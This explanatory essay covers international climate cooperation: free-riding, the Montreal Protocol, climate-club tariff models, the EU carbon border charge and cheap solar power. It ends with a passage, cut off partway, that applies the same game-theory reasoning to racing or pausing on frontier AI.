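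Aklin and colleagues then ran three experiments with over 10,000 people in large emitting countries, including China, India and the United States. In one, each person said how much their country should cut its emissions, read about an invented pledge by another country, and then answered again. Pledges that depended on what others did had no detectable effect. An unconditional pledge raised people's answers slightly, but only if it went beyond the cut they had originally wanted.

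In another experiment, people chose which of two poorer countries should receive money and technical help. They tended to avoid countries that offered little on their own and promised more only in return for something. In the last experiment, people chose between pledges for their own country. Most preferred unconditional cuts up to the level described as necessary to prevent dangerous warming, and preferred any further cuts to depend on other countries.

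Two of the three researchers had already argued that free-riding is overrated, but they published their analysis plan before collecting the data, which made it harder for them to pick convenient results. The bigger weakness is that ordinary voters may worry much less about foreign free-riders than steelmakers do, because steelmakers lose orders if their competitors abroad don't pay for their emissions. For this reason, Canada has given its trade-exposed industries rebates on their carbon price, and the European Union has given its industries free permits.

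### How both accounts can be true

The steelmaker's complaint is a domestic objection caused by other countries' free-riding. An oil company's objection has a different cause, because the company would lose its business under strict climate policy even if every country adopted the same rules. Rowan points out that equal rules could therefore split the opposition. Steelmakers might drop their objections or even support the policy, while coal and oil companies would keep fighting it.

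The two causes also block different cuts. Suppose again that a tonne of emissions does $200 of harm worldwide. In Nordhaus's figures, the United States bears about 16% of the damage, or $32. A cut that costs less than $32 per tonne would benefit Americans even if no other country did anything, so free-riding can't explain why their government refuses to make it, and domestic opposition probably does. A cut that costs between $32 and $200 per tonne would benefit the world but not the United States, so even an American government with no coal lobby to fear would have reason to leave it to other countries.

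The importance of each cause therefore depends mostly on the estimate of damage. Under Nordhaus's cost formula, an American government that ignored its lobbies but still served only its own people would make 16% of the efficient cuts, and free-riding would account for the other 84%. On Bilal and Känzig's much higher estimate, most American cuts would pay for themselves, so domestic opposition would explain nearly all of the American shortfall. For small countries, free-riding remains the larger obstacle on either estimate, unless their voters are as willing as Sweden's to pay for benefits to other countries.

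Aklin and Mildenberger's argument is therefore strongest in explaining why governments neglect even the cuts that would pay for themselves. It is weaker for the deep cuts that 1.5°C requires, many of which cost most countries more than they would get back. Even a treaty that stopped free-riding completely would need approval from legislatures where coal and oil companies have influence. Colgan and colleagues think negotiators and scholars have given too little attention to compensating the losers within countries. For the cheapest cuts, replacing the wages of miners in places like Bełchatów might achieve more than penalising free-riders abroad.

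## Why the ozone treaty succeeded

Free-riding and industry opposition also hindered efforts to protect the ozone layer, but governments overcame both. Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Under it, governments have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty.

### From a 1974 paper to a near-total ban

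Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays since the 1930s, could destroy this ozone. CFCs stay in the lower atmosphere for decades without reacting. Higher up, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy ozone repeatedly. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer was thinning sharply over Antarctica each spring, as NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) recounts.

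Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. The first targets were modest, and they soon tightened:

| Agreed | What developed countries had to do about CFCs |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Halve production and use by 1998 |
| 1990 | End them by 2000 |
| 1992 | End them by 1996 |

Developing countries got extra time, until 2010, to phase out CFCs. CFCs last so long in the atmosphere that the original 50% cut would have let chlorine keep building up, so most of the treaty's achievement comes from later decisions to tighten it.

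The ozone layer is recovering slowly. Since about 2000, ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The official 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to 1980 levels around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NASA now puts the Antarctic date in the 2070s. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

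The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which trapped the cold air in which chlorine destroys ozone. If there had been as much chlorine as in 2000, the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger.

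### Trade restrictions and the fund

The protocol banned members from importing CFCs from non-members. Later it also banned them from exporting CFCs to non-members and from importing non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Barrett found that Kyoto lacked such a deterrent.

Suppose giving up CFCs would cost a country $10 million a year, even after counting its own benefit from a healthier ozone layer. It has 20 trading partners, and while it stays out of the treaty, a trade ban costs it $1 million a year for each partner that has joined. Staying out is cheaper if five partners have joined, but joining is cheaper once more than ten have. Each new member raises the cost of staying out for the remaining countries, whereas in Barrett's basic model a country has no reason to join once enough others have. The trade ban can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance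 game.

The threat to ban CFC imports was also easy to believe, because a ban mostly helps the members' own manufacturers, whereas countries that punish a free-rider by polluting more hurt themselves. A ban also removes much of the reason to move a CFC factory to a country outside the treaty.

Poorer countries still objected to paying for a problem that rich ones had caused. In 1990 governments set up the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They promised $160 million over three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

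In the trade example, if the fund covers $6 million of the country's $10 million loss, it will join once more than four partners have joined, instead of more than ten. The fund and the trade restrictions reinforced each other, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. The timing of China's and India's decisions suggests that money mattered, but the trade restrictions were tightening in the same years. South Korea is a clearer case of trade pressure, because it exported cars and appliances and joined in 1992 largely to protect those sales.

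The fund is tiny by the standards of climate finance. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new money and the rest is unspent funds. That is about $230 million a year, while the climate finance goal for 2035 is $300 billion a year, roughly 1,300 times as much. The new total is down from a record $965 million for 2024–2026, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that 2027–2029 would require at least $1.23 billion, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

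### Reviews that could change the targets

The protocol requires regular reviews by panels of scientists and technical experts, and it lets members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new limits then bind every member without further ratification. Members have so far agreed on these changes by consensus, but a country that wants to block one knows it could be outvoted, which can't happen in the climate talks.

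Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the treaty, gives much of the credit to the technical panels. On these panels, engineers from companies that used CFCs worked out where they could replace the chemicals and how soon. Governments could then set tighter limits knowing that industry could meet them. The climate convention also has scientific reviews, but the global stocktake can't change any country's target.

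Independent measurements of the air have also exposed cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were using the gas to make insulating foam. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

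The protocol still has gaps. For example, it exempts chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals, because negotiators expected this use to decline and only 0.5% of the amount produced to escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that those assumptions have not held.

### Would rich countries have acted alone?

These provisions may get too much credit if the main countries would have banned CFCs without them. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States backed one treaty and rejected the other because of what each would cost and bring Americans. He compares estimates from the time, in billions of dollars:

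| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, everyone complies | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| Montreal, only the US complies | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto, everyone complies | 12 | 325 | −313 |

The Montreal figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency, and most of the benefit is the value of avoiding skin cancer deaths far into the future. The Kyoto figures come from a model by Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

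On these numbers, protecting the ozone layer was not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States, because acting alone would have returned about $65 for each dollar spent. Sunstein points out that many countries cut CFCs on their own, and the United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978.

The agency used a relatively low discount rate, which raises the present value of benefits that arrive late. But even if raising the rate from 2% to 4% divided all the benefits by about seven, as it does for damage a century away, a return of 65 to 1 would still be about 9 to 1. The Kyoto comparison depends more on the model. Kyoto's estimated benefit would have to be 27 times larger to cover the cost, and newer estimates of climate damage are several times higher than the ones economists used in the 1990s. Sunstein argues only that American officials believed something like these figures, and doesn't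 endorse either set.

Barrett reached a similar view of the payoffs in his book *Environment and Statecraft*, on which Sunstein draws. If rich countries would have banned the chemicals anyway, the treaty mainly served to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to them. The table shows that with everyone complying, the United States gained $2.2 trillion more than it would have by acting alone, at no extra cost. It could have paid for the whole $240 million fund and still been far better off, so it had enough reason to pay for everyone. Donors to climate funds, by contrast, each prefer that the others pay.

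The payoffs explain Europe's behaviour less well. Europeans get skin cancer too, yet the European Community resisted deep cuts in 1986 and 1987. Britain and France had large CFC producers with export markets to protect. The Reagan administration was also divided, and Interior Secretary Donald Hodel reportedly suggested that people rely on hats and sunglasses instead. Governments don't always pursue large national benefits, as the neglect of flood defences also shows.

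### Why industry changed its position

CFC makers had fought regulation for over a decade, but they were easier to win over than coal or oil companies. Fewer than twenty companies made most of the world's supply. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter of it, but CFCs brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue.

In September 1986, a year before the treaty, the main American industry group said it would accept international limits on the growth of CFCs. An environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency, which was now under a deadline to decide whether to regulate CFCs. If American companies were going to face limits at home, they wanted their foreign competitors to face them too.

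The timing of DuPont's decisions counts against the strong version of a more cynical explanation, that the company already had substitutes for CFCs and wanted the treaty to create a market for them. DuPont did profit from substitutes later, but it had cut back its research on them in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it only in 1986. In early March 1988, six months after governments signed the protocol, its chairman was still telling senators that the science didn't justify drastic cuts. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone was thinning over populated areas as well, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

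Substitutes for CFCs weren't simply available in 1987. Companies developed many of them because they expected limits on CFCs, and the limits became easier to tighten as the substitutes improved. Regulation and the expectation of more therefore did much to change industry's position, so that change isn't a separate explanation of the treaty's success.

### Why carbon dioxide is harder

The climate problem is far larger than any of this. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and nearly every business and household uses them. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein had paid too little attention to how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much more people must do to deal with it. DuPont could stop making CFCs and still sell other chemicals, but a coal company has little other business if it stops mining coal.

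Ozone loss and climate change also harm different people. Ozone loss threatened fair-skinned people in rich countries, whose governments could afford to act and whose companies made the chemicals. Climate change does much of its worst damage in hot, poor countries that have emitted little. Better policy design can't fully correct this imbalance. Orszag and Dinan (2008), economists at the Congressional Budget Office, agreed with Sunstein that a worldwide system of economic incentives would make emissions cuts cheaper, but thought it much less likely to change how the benefits are distributed.

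The ozone treaty's trade restrictions are also harder to copy for climate change. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but making almost any product releases some carbon dioxide, and they can't tell how much by inspecting the product. A complete ban on trade with non-members would also cost members far more than a ban on a few chemicals did.

### The Kigali Amendment

The Montreal Protocol's approach did suit one group of greenhouse gases, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Manufacturers had replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals with HFCs, which don't destroy ozone but warm the planet, often thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. By 2016 HFC use was growing by 10–15% a year, partly because of the protocol. That October, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the protocol to phase HFCs down.

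Developed countries must cut their production and use of HFCs by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to cut theirs by 80%, and a smaller group, including India, must reach 85% by 2047. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), world production and use peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and 175 of the protocol's 198 parties have ratified the amendment.

The amendment could avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to NOAA's summary of the 2022 assessment. The amendment's own contribution is probably smaller, because the estimate assumes that HFC use would otherwise keep growing, but some governments had begun to restrict HFCs before 2016.

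Kigali also helps distinguish between the explanations for Montreal's success. Like carbon dioxide, HFCs harm the climate, so a country that cuts them gets only a small part of the benefit, and the ban on trading HFCs with non-members doesn't start until 2033. Yet most countries have joined. The US Senate, which had voted 95 to 0 against a treaty like Kyoto, approved Kigali by 69 to 27 in 2022. Developing countries had accepted limits too, and American manufacturers supported Kigali because they already sold the replacements.

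A country can therefore agree to cuts without a huge national benefit if the cuts are cheap and the main companies expect to profit from them. For a large country, cheap cuts can even pay for themselves. Small countries had other reasons to join, because the fund paid much of the cost for the poorer ones and the others faced a future trade ban if they stayed out.

The amendment has its own weaknesses. It limits how much HFC countries make and use, but not how much leaks from old air conditioners. Fluorinated gases equivalent to 61 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide will enter products by 2050, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a briefing by an environmental institute. Maintaining equipment better and recovering the gases could keep much of that out of the air. Scientists also measure more HFC-23, an especially potent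 gas, than countries' reports account for. In November 2026 governments responded by asking for more research and encouraging countries to share data voluntarily.

The protocol has never limited nitrous oxide, although the gas destroys ozone and warms the planet. In 2009 A. R. Ravishankara and colleagues found that human emissions of nitrous oxide had come to threaten the ozone layer more than those of any other gas. Most of these emissions come from fertiliser and manure on millions of farms. No single producer has a role like DuPont's, and there is no simple substitute for fertiliser or manure.

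## Trade penalties and cheaper clean technology

The Montreal Protocol penalised countries that stayed out, and companies kept finding better substitutes for the chemicals it banned. Governments could try both approaches on carbon dioxide by taxing imports from countries that refuse to cut emissions and making clean technology so cheap that countries adopt it for their own benefit.

### Nordhaus's climate club

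A climate club is a group of countries that cut emissions together and put a trade penalty on non-members. In Nordhaus's version, each member charges its emitters at least an agreed carbon price, through a tax or a permit market. Members also put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members.

Unlike emitting more as punishment, imposing a small tariff usually benefits the country that does it, because the government collects revenue and some foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers. Members can also aim a tariff at one free-rider without giving up their own emissions cuts.

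Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. In one example, the carbon price is $25 a tonne, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Its yearly gains and losses, in billions of dollars, are:

| | US stays out | US joins | Effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | +7.0 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | −8.6 | +35.5 | +44.1 |

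Without a tariff, the United States spends $11.6 billion more on emissions cuts if it joins, and avoids $3.4 billion more in climate damage at home. With the tariff, staying out costs it $15.6 billion in trade, while joining brings in $36.7 billion from taxing the countries still outside.

Most of the incentive in this example therefore comes from the right to tax outsiders, and that part of the incentive would disappear if everyone joined. The club could still hold together, but by a much smaller margin. With a 2% tariff, leaving a club that included every other region would cost the United States about $10 billion a year in trade and save it $8.2 billion.

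Nordhaus ran the model with four carbon prices and with tariffs from zero to 10%. With no tariff, no region joined the club at any of the four prices. A club that started with Kyoto's original members and no penalty fell apart in every simulation.

| Carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if every region joins | What tariffs achieve |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Tariffs of 2–3% bring in all or nearly all regions |
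| $25 | 18% | The same |
| $50 | 36% | A 5% tariff secures over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Even a 10% tariff leaves some regions outside |

### Why a high carbon price breaks the club

At medium tariff rates, a club with a target carbon price of $100 a tonne produced a lower average price across the world than one with a target of $50, because so few regions joined. If the global damage and the club's price are both $25 a tonne, a country that bears 10% of the damage would charge $2.50 on its own and would have to raise its price by $22.50 to join. If both are $100, it would have to raise its price by $90.

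Under Nordhaus's cost formula, the net cost of joining grows with the square of the carbon price, so quadrupling the price would raise the American cost 16-fold, from $8.2 billion to about $131 billion. The harm from a given tariff stays the same, so most regions choose to accept the tariff rather than join. Each region that stays out also leaves fewer members to impose the tariff, which reduces the penalty for the next region that stays out.

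This is a serious limitation, because estimates of the damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide have risen. Nordhaus used a central estimate of $24, while the US Environmental Protection Agency put it at about $190 in 2023. A club that can keep its members only at carbon prices up to about $50 a tonne would leave many worthwhile cuts unmade.

If better technology halved the cost of every emissions cut, a $50 carbon price would achieve the 72% reduction that takes $100 in the model, at half the total cost. Cheaper cuts reduced the number of countries that signed in Barrett's model without trade penalties, but in a club they make it easier to hold members to a given emissions cut, because any country that leaves still faces the tariff.

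### Unequal countries and two-tier clubs

In *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, Bourany (2025) dropped Nordhaus's assumption of equal damage and built a model in which countries differ in how much warming harms them, which fuels they use and sell, and how much they trade. He then searched for the combination of members, carbon tax and tariff that would do the most good worldwide.

The best club has a carbon tax of $110 a tonne and a 50% tariff on outsiders. It includes every country except Russia, other former Soviet countries, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. If every country had to join, the best tax would be $130. Lowering it to $110 brings in several poorer countries in South Asia and Africa, and some in the Middle East, that would otherwise stay out at any tariff.

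The big fossil fuel producers stay out because a carbon tax would cost them a lot, and they trade relatively few other goods, so losing all of that other trade would hurt them less than joining. In the basic version of the model, they can keep selling oil and gas to members without a tariff. When Bourany allows members to tax those fuels too, every country joins and the club can raise its carbon tax.

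Both models need many countries to join at about the same time. Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, considers how two large economies could act without waiting for the rest. They would form a first tier and choose their own carbon prices. Every other country would have to charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average price or face tariffs. The first tier would set this fraction, called the match rate, just low enough that other countries would rather comply than start a trade war.

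Matching gives the first tier a reason to do more. If each tonne it cuts leads other countries to cut another tonne, it gets twice the benefit for the same spending, much as a donor may give more when someone else promises to match the gift. Here are Iverson's results for the United States and the European Union, converted into dollars for a world where each tonne does $200 of harm:

| Arrangement | US and EU carbon price | Price elsewhere | Global cuts, compared with the efficient level |
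|---|---|---|---|
| Every country acts alone | $22 | Very low | 7% |
| Ordinary club of the US and EU | $44 | Unchanged | 9% |
| Two-tier club | $120 | $52 | 32% |

The two-tier club achieves much more than an ordinary club of the same two members, but only a third of the efficient level of global cuts. It also depends on the United States, which in 2025 threatened tariffs to stop a carbon charge on shipping. Iverson finds that the EU could form a stable first tier with Britain or Australia instead, but the EU and US would both do better together. China would not gain from leading. If the first tier's members don't cooperate, perhaps because one is too powerful to punish, global cuts fall to 16% of the efficient level.

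### Retaliation, trade law and poorer exporters

Nordhaus's results assume that outsiders accept the tariff without imposing their own. Bourany modelled retaliation and found that it makes leaving the club more attractive when the carbon tax is high and the club's tariff is moderate. A large enough club can still win by threatening a wider trade war, because outsiders would lose more than members would. Relying on that threat is risky, since both sides suffer if the outsiders don't give in.

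Trade law is another obstacle. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit when members can charge higher tariffs on some countries' goods than on others'. Nordhaus thought it unwise to fit his tariff into the existing exceptions, so he proposed amending trade law to permit the tariff within a climate treaty and to forbid retaliation against it. But the WTO normally decides by consensus, so the countries that expected to pay the tariff could block the amendment. Nordhaus also warned that a climate club could endanger the open trading system, and he offered his results as an extended example rather than a specific treaty proposal.

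A club would also make demands on countries that did little to cause climate change. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries but expect others to meet the club's terms once they reached middle income, so the terms would apply to India and South Africa. South Africa relies heavily on coal, and in his model it would prefer a carbon price of $9, while the EU would prefer $38.

Richer members could compensate poorer ones, but Nordhaus left such payments out because he thought they could make a club unstable. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can change the split. Two can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and then the third can offer one of them a better deal. Nordhaus may have been too pessimistic, since the ozone fund paid poorer countries for decades without breaking up the treaty. In Bourany's model, payments help poorer members far more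 than they cost richer ones, but free-riding limits the total to roughly the $300 billion a year that governments promised in Baku.

Iverson anticipates the accusation of "neocolonial bullying". He replies that any solution to free-riding needs some coercion, and that second-tier countries would gain the most, because they would suffer less warming while charging lower carbon prices than the first tier. This answers the complaint about money better than the one about power, since the second tier would have no say over the match rate and the first tier has every reason to set it as high as it can.

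### The EU's carbon border charge

No government has created a club like Nordhaus's. The G7 group of rich countries launched a body called the Climate Club in 2022, but it has neither a common carbon price nor a tariff. The nearest working example is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a charge on the carbon dioxide released in producing imported iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. The charge has applied since 1 January 2026, after a trial period in which importers only had to report emissions. Importers will buy the first certificates in 2027 to cover their 2026 imports.

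The price of a certificate follows the price of permits in the EU's carbon market. Suppose that price is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and making a tonne of imported steel released two tonnes of the gas. The full charge is €160. If the steelmaker paid a carbon price of €20 a tonne in its own country, the importer deducts €40 and owes €120. European steelmakers still receive many of their permits free, so importers get a matching reduction. Under the law the EU adopted in 2023, both the free permits and the reduction end by 2034.

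The deduction gives other governments a reason to price carbon. If the exporting country charged €80 itself, it would collect the whole €160 and the EU would get nothing. Türkiye passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for a national carbon market. This is the clearest case of a response to the EU, because Türkiye sells about two-fifths of its exports there. Brazil and India have also created legal frameworks for carbon markets. China extended its own market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, but it had planned for years to widen the market, so the EU's charge may only have affected the timing. Britain plans to start its own border charge in 2027.

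The EU's charge is a weaker tool than a club tariff because it depends on the product rather than the country's climate policy. A country pays nothing for the emissions from coal it burns to light its own homes. Nordhaus notes that such a charge would barely affect American coal power, a large source of emissions, because the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity. A foreign steel company can also lower its charge without cutting its emissions by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere.

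The charge is also small compared with the value of most goods. Bourany puts the typical carbon content of production at about 0.3 kilograms per dollar, so a carbon price of $100 a tonne adds only 3% to the cost. A carbon charge would have to price the carbon in imports at about $1,250 a tonne to put as much pressure on outsiders as his 50% tariff. If trade rules require the same price at the border as inside the club, most of that pressure disappears. Iverson cites work by Farid Farrokhi and Ahmad Lashkaripour, which found that border charges do little to increase emissions cuts worldwide, while a club led by the United States, the EU and China could achieve 68% of the efficient level of cuts.

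This doesn't make the charge a failure, because its main purpose is to stop carbon leakage. It lets the EU end free permits without giving an advantage to foreign steelmakers that pay no carbon price, which may weaken one of the main domestic objections to climate policy.

Even this limited measure has met strong resistance. Russia filed a complaint at the WTO in May 2025. India and China call the charge protectionist and have repeatedly raised it in the climate talks. The United States got the EU to promise more flexibility in an August 2025 trade deal. Poorer exporters also object that the law doesn't exempt them and that the revenue goes to European budgets. A uniform tariff on all these countries' goods would presumably provoke a stronger reaction.

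### How solar power became cheap

Governments have had more success in making clean technology cheaper. In 2008, forecasters expected the cost of solar panels to fall by 25 to 40% by the 2020s. It fell by more than 90%, according to a comparison by Adair Turner, co-chair of the Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of energy, industry and finance leaders, reported by Wolf in *المناخ.. تقدم تقني لا يواكب التحديات العالمية*. Wind turbines became 40% cheaper after inflation. Battery costs fell by 45% in 2025 alone, according to Santa Barbara Independent's *Clean Electricity Outpaces Global Demand* (2026). Renewables are now the cheapest source of new electricity in most markets, according to an International Renewable Energy Agency report cited in HeadTopics' *Renewables Surpass Coal as Global Electricity Demand Rises*.

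As a common rule of thumb, the cost of solar panels falls by about 20% each time the total number ever made doubles. Ten doublings would multiply that total by about a thousand and reduce the cost by 89% (0.8 to the power of 10 is 0.107). The first doublings are the hardest to pay for, because panels are still expensive and few people want them.

Government policy created much of the early demand for solar panels. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s. In 2000 Germany guaranteed people who sold solar power to the grid 20 years of prices far above the market rate, and added the cost to consumers' electricity bills. Chinese manufacturers, with support from national and local governments, built huge factories to meet this demand, and China later became the largest buyer too. Wolf says government policy and investment, above all Chinese investment, drove the change.

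Germany produces only about 5% of the world's output, so the benefit to its own climate could hardly have justified the price it paid for early solar panels. It also hoped to build a solar industry. Chinese competitors later drove most German panel makers out of business, but buyers everywhere still benefited from cheaper panels.

### Early adopters and the countries that follow

The political scientist Thomas Hale gave a general account of this process in *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020). He argued that climate action differs from a standard prisoner's dilemma in three ways. Countries that cut emissions often gain other benefits, such as cleaner air or new industries. Some countries want to act more than others. And action by some can make it cheaper or easier for others to follow. He concluded that international agreements should help willing countries go first and draw in the rest over time.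 He thought the Paris Agreement, with its repeated rounds of pledges, suited this approach.

The ten equal countries show how it could work. Each can make a cut that costs $50 and brings every country $20. Now suppose that each country that acts lowers the cost for the others by $10, and that four countries would get some extra benefit at home:

| Country | Cost when its turn comes | Benefit to itself | Does it act? |
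|---|---|---|---|
| First | $50 | $20 + $35 | Yes |
| Second | $40 | $20 + $25 | Yes |
| Third | $30 | $20 + $15 | Yes |
| Fourth | $20 | $20 + $5 | Yes |
| The other six | $10 or less | $20 | Yes |

All ten act without a treaty or a penalty. The last six need no extra benefit, because the cut now costs less than the $20 it brings them. But if the second country's extra benefit were $15 instead of $25, it would refuse to pay $40 for a benefit of $35, and only the first country would act. In that case, a subsidy of just over $5 to the second country would bring in all the others.

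Solar power fits this account well. In the first quarter of 2026, when the war in Iran had made imported fuel expensive, the Philippines imported about three times as many Chinese solar panels as a year earlier, HeadTopics reports. Cheaper electricity gave Filipino households a reason to switch to solar even without a climate agreement. At COP31, about 80 countries backed a voluntary pledge to use more electricity in place of other energy.

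The account fits other emissions less well. Avoiding deforestation, for example, doesn't get easier for farmers as more land is protected. According to the Energy Transitions Commission's *Clean electricity supplied 40% of new energy demand in 2025* (2026), clean electricity could eliminate around 60% of global emissions, mostly from power stations and road transport, at little or no extra cost. The other 40% comes from aviation, shipping, high-temperature industry and parts of agriculture, where clean options cost more or are still at an early stage. Companies have announced about 1,000 clean industrial projects, but fewer than 20% have reached a final investment decision.

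Tariffs can also raise the price of clean technology. HeadTopics mentions that American tariffs on Chinese products could slow the move to clean energy. Nordhaus's tariff would have the same side effect if China stayed outside the club, because it would apply to all imports from China, including solar panels and batteries.

### Why cheap clean energy has not pushed fossil fuels out

Clean energy has so far mostly met new demand. Alto Adige's *I prezzi del petrolio più alti stanno facendo calare le emissioni* (2026) reports projections from the *Nature Climate Change* study behind the Global Carbon Project's two-thirds figure. The study estimates that solar and wind power will avoid 4.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, and electric vehicles another 240 million. But growing energy demand could add 2.59 billion tonnes to yearly emissions between 2025 and 2028, and on current trends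 the three technologies would offset only 64% of that.

The remaining 0.93 billion tonnes would raise fossil emissions by about 0.8% a year. To hold them level, the emissions avoided by clean technology would have to grow about 56% faster than they do now, or demand would have to grow more slowly.

Renewables supplied 99% of the growth in the world's electricity in 2025, according to the Energy Transitions Commission, yet clean electricity covered only 40% of the growth in energy demand, largely because electricity is a small share of energy use. For example, suppose a country uses 20 units of electricity and burns 80 units of fuel directly in cars, boilers and factories. If electricity use grows by 4% and fuel use by 1.5%, the country needs 0.8 more units of electricity and 1.2 more units of fuel. Even if all the new electricity is clean, it covers only 40% of the total increase.

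Modern Power Systems reports a higher estimate from the International Energy Agency, which found that low-emissions sources, including nuclear and hydropower, met nearly 60% of the growth in energy demand. Fossil fuel use still grew by either estimate.

Clean energy has begun to displace fossil fuels in the power sector. Coal-fired and oil-fired generation both fell in 2025. Deng, Zhu and colleagues estimate in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (2026) that power stations' emissions fell by 0.9% that year, while total fossil emissions rose by 0.7%. But the Energy Transitions Commission found that in India, where electricity demand is growing by 6.4% a year, new clean power is meeting that growth instead of replacing coal.

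Power grids also limit how much clean energy people can use. Around 375 gigawatts of renewable projects are waiting for permits or grid connections in Europe, and about 2,300 gigawatts of projects are waiting for connections in the United States. In the first half of 2026, nearly 10% of the power China's wind and solar farms could have produced was wasted because of grid limits.

Experts disagree about how soon emissions will peak. In La Nación's *Heat-trapping carbon pollution drops, but scientists cite the Iran war* (2026), Niklas Höhne of the NewClimate Institute says the peak is near or already here, because the switch to electric vehicles is permanent. Malte Meinshausen of the University of Melbourne points out that high oil prices have enriched producers outside the Persian Gulf, which helps them look for more oil.

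Existing coal plants are especially hard to displace because their owners have already paid to build them. Suppose electricity from a new coal plant costs $80 per megawatt-hour, of which $35 is for fuel and other running costs, and electricity from a new solar farm costs $45. Nobody would build the coal plant, but an existing one can still undercut the solar farm. Coal power releases roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a carbon price of $20 a tonne would raise the old plant's running costs to about $55 and make the solar farm cheaper. That price is well within the range at which Nordhaus's club could keep its members.

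## Which of these obstacles apply to frontier AI

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, can cause harm across borders, as carbon dioxide does. Criminals can use a model built in one country to attack computers in another, and a system its developers could no longer control would endanger people everywhere. For this reason, the philosopher Tim Juvshik calls climate change "a particularly close parallel" in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*.

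People disagree far more about the size of these harms than climate scientists do about warming. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) cites surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, 38% to 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute) instead compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control.

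### Safety as a public good

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues treat precautions against AI harms as a global public good, like a stable climate. Everyone benefits when a developer tests a model thoroughly, but the developer pays for the tests and loses time. Suppose a delay for more testing costs a country $4 billion and prevents $10 billion of damage worldwide, a quarter of it at home. The world gains $6 billion, but the country loses $1.5 billion and so has reason to skip the extra tests.

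If the same tests prevented $1 trillion of damage, the country's own share of the benefit, a quarter, would be $250 billion, and it would run the tests whatever anyone else did. Free-riding therefore matters less as the danger grows, as it did for the United States with CFCs. Blomquist and colleagues similarly argue that powerful states may have enough at stake to provide some safety alone.

But a country that skips precautions on AI may also get ahead of its rivals. A country that keeps burning coal saves money and may win some export orders, but it doesn't gain the power to dominate its neighbours. This makes restraint harder for AI than the public-good argument alone suggests. Governments may also be less willing to share safety research with rivals, because some of it improves a model's abilities too.

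### The choice to pause or race

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to pause work on more advanced AI or race ahead. The numbers here are only an illustration. If both pause, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each gets 2. Racing also brings a chance p of a catastrophe that would cost each side 20, so if anyone races, both lose 20p on average. One state's payoffs are:

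| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state pauses | 3 | −20p |
| The state races | 5 − 20p | 2 − 20p |

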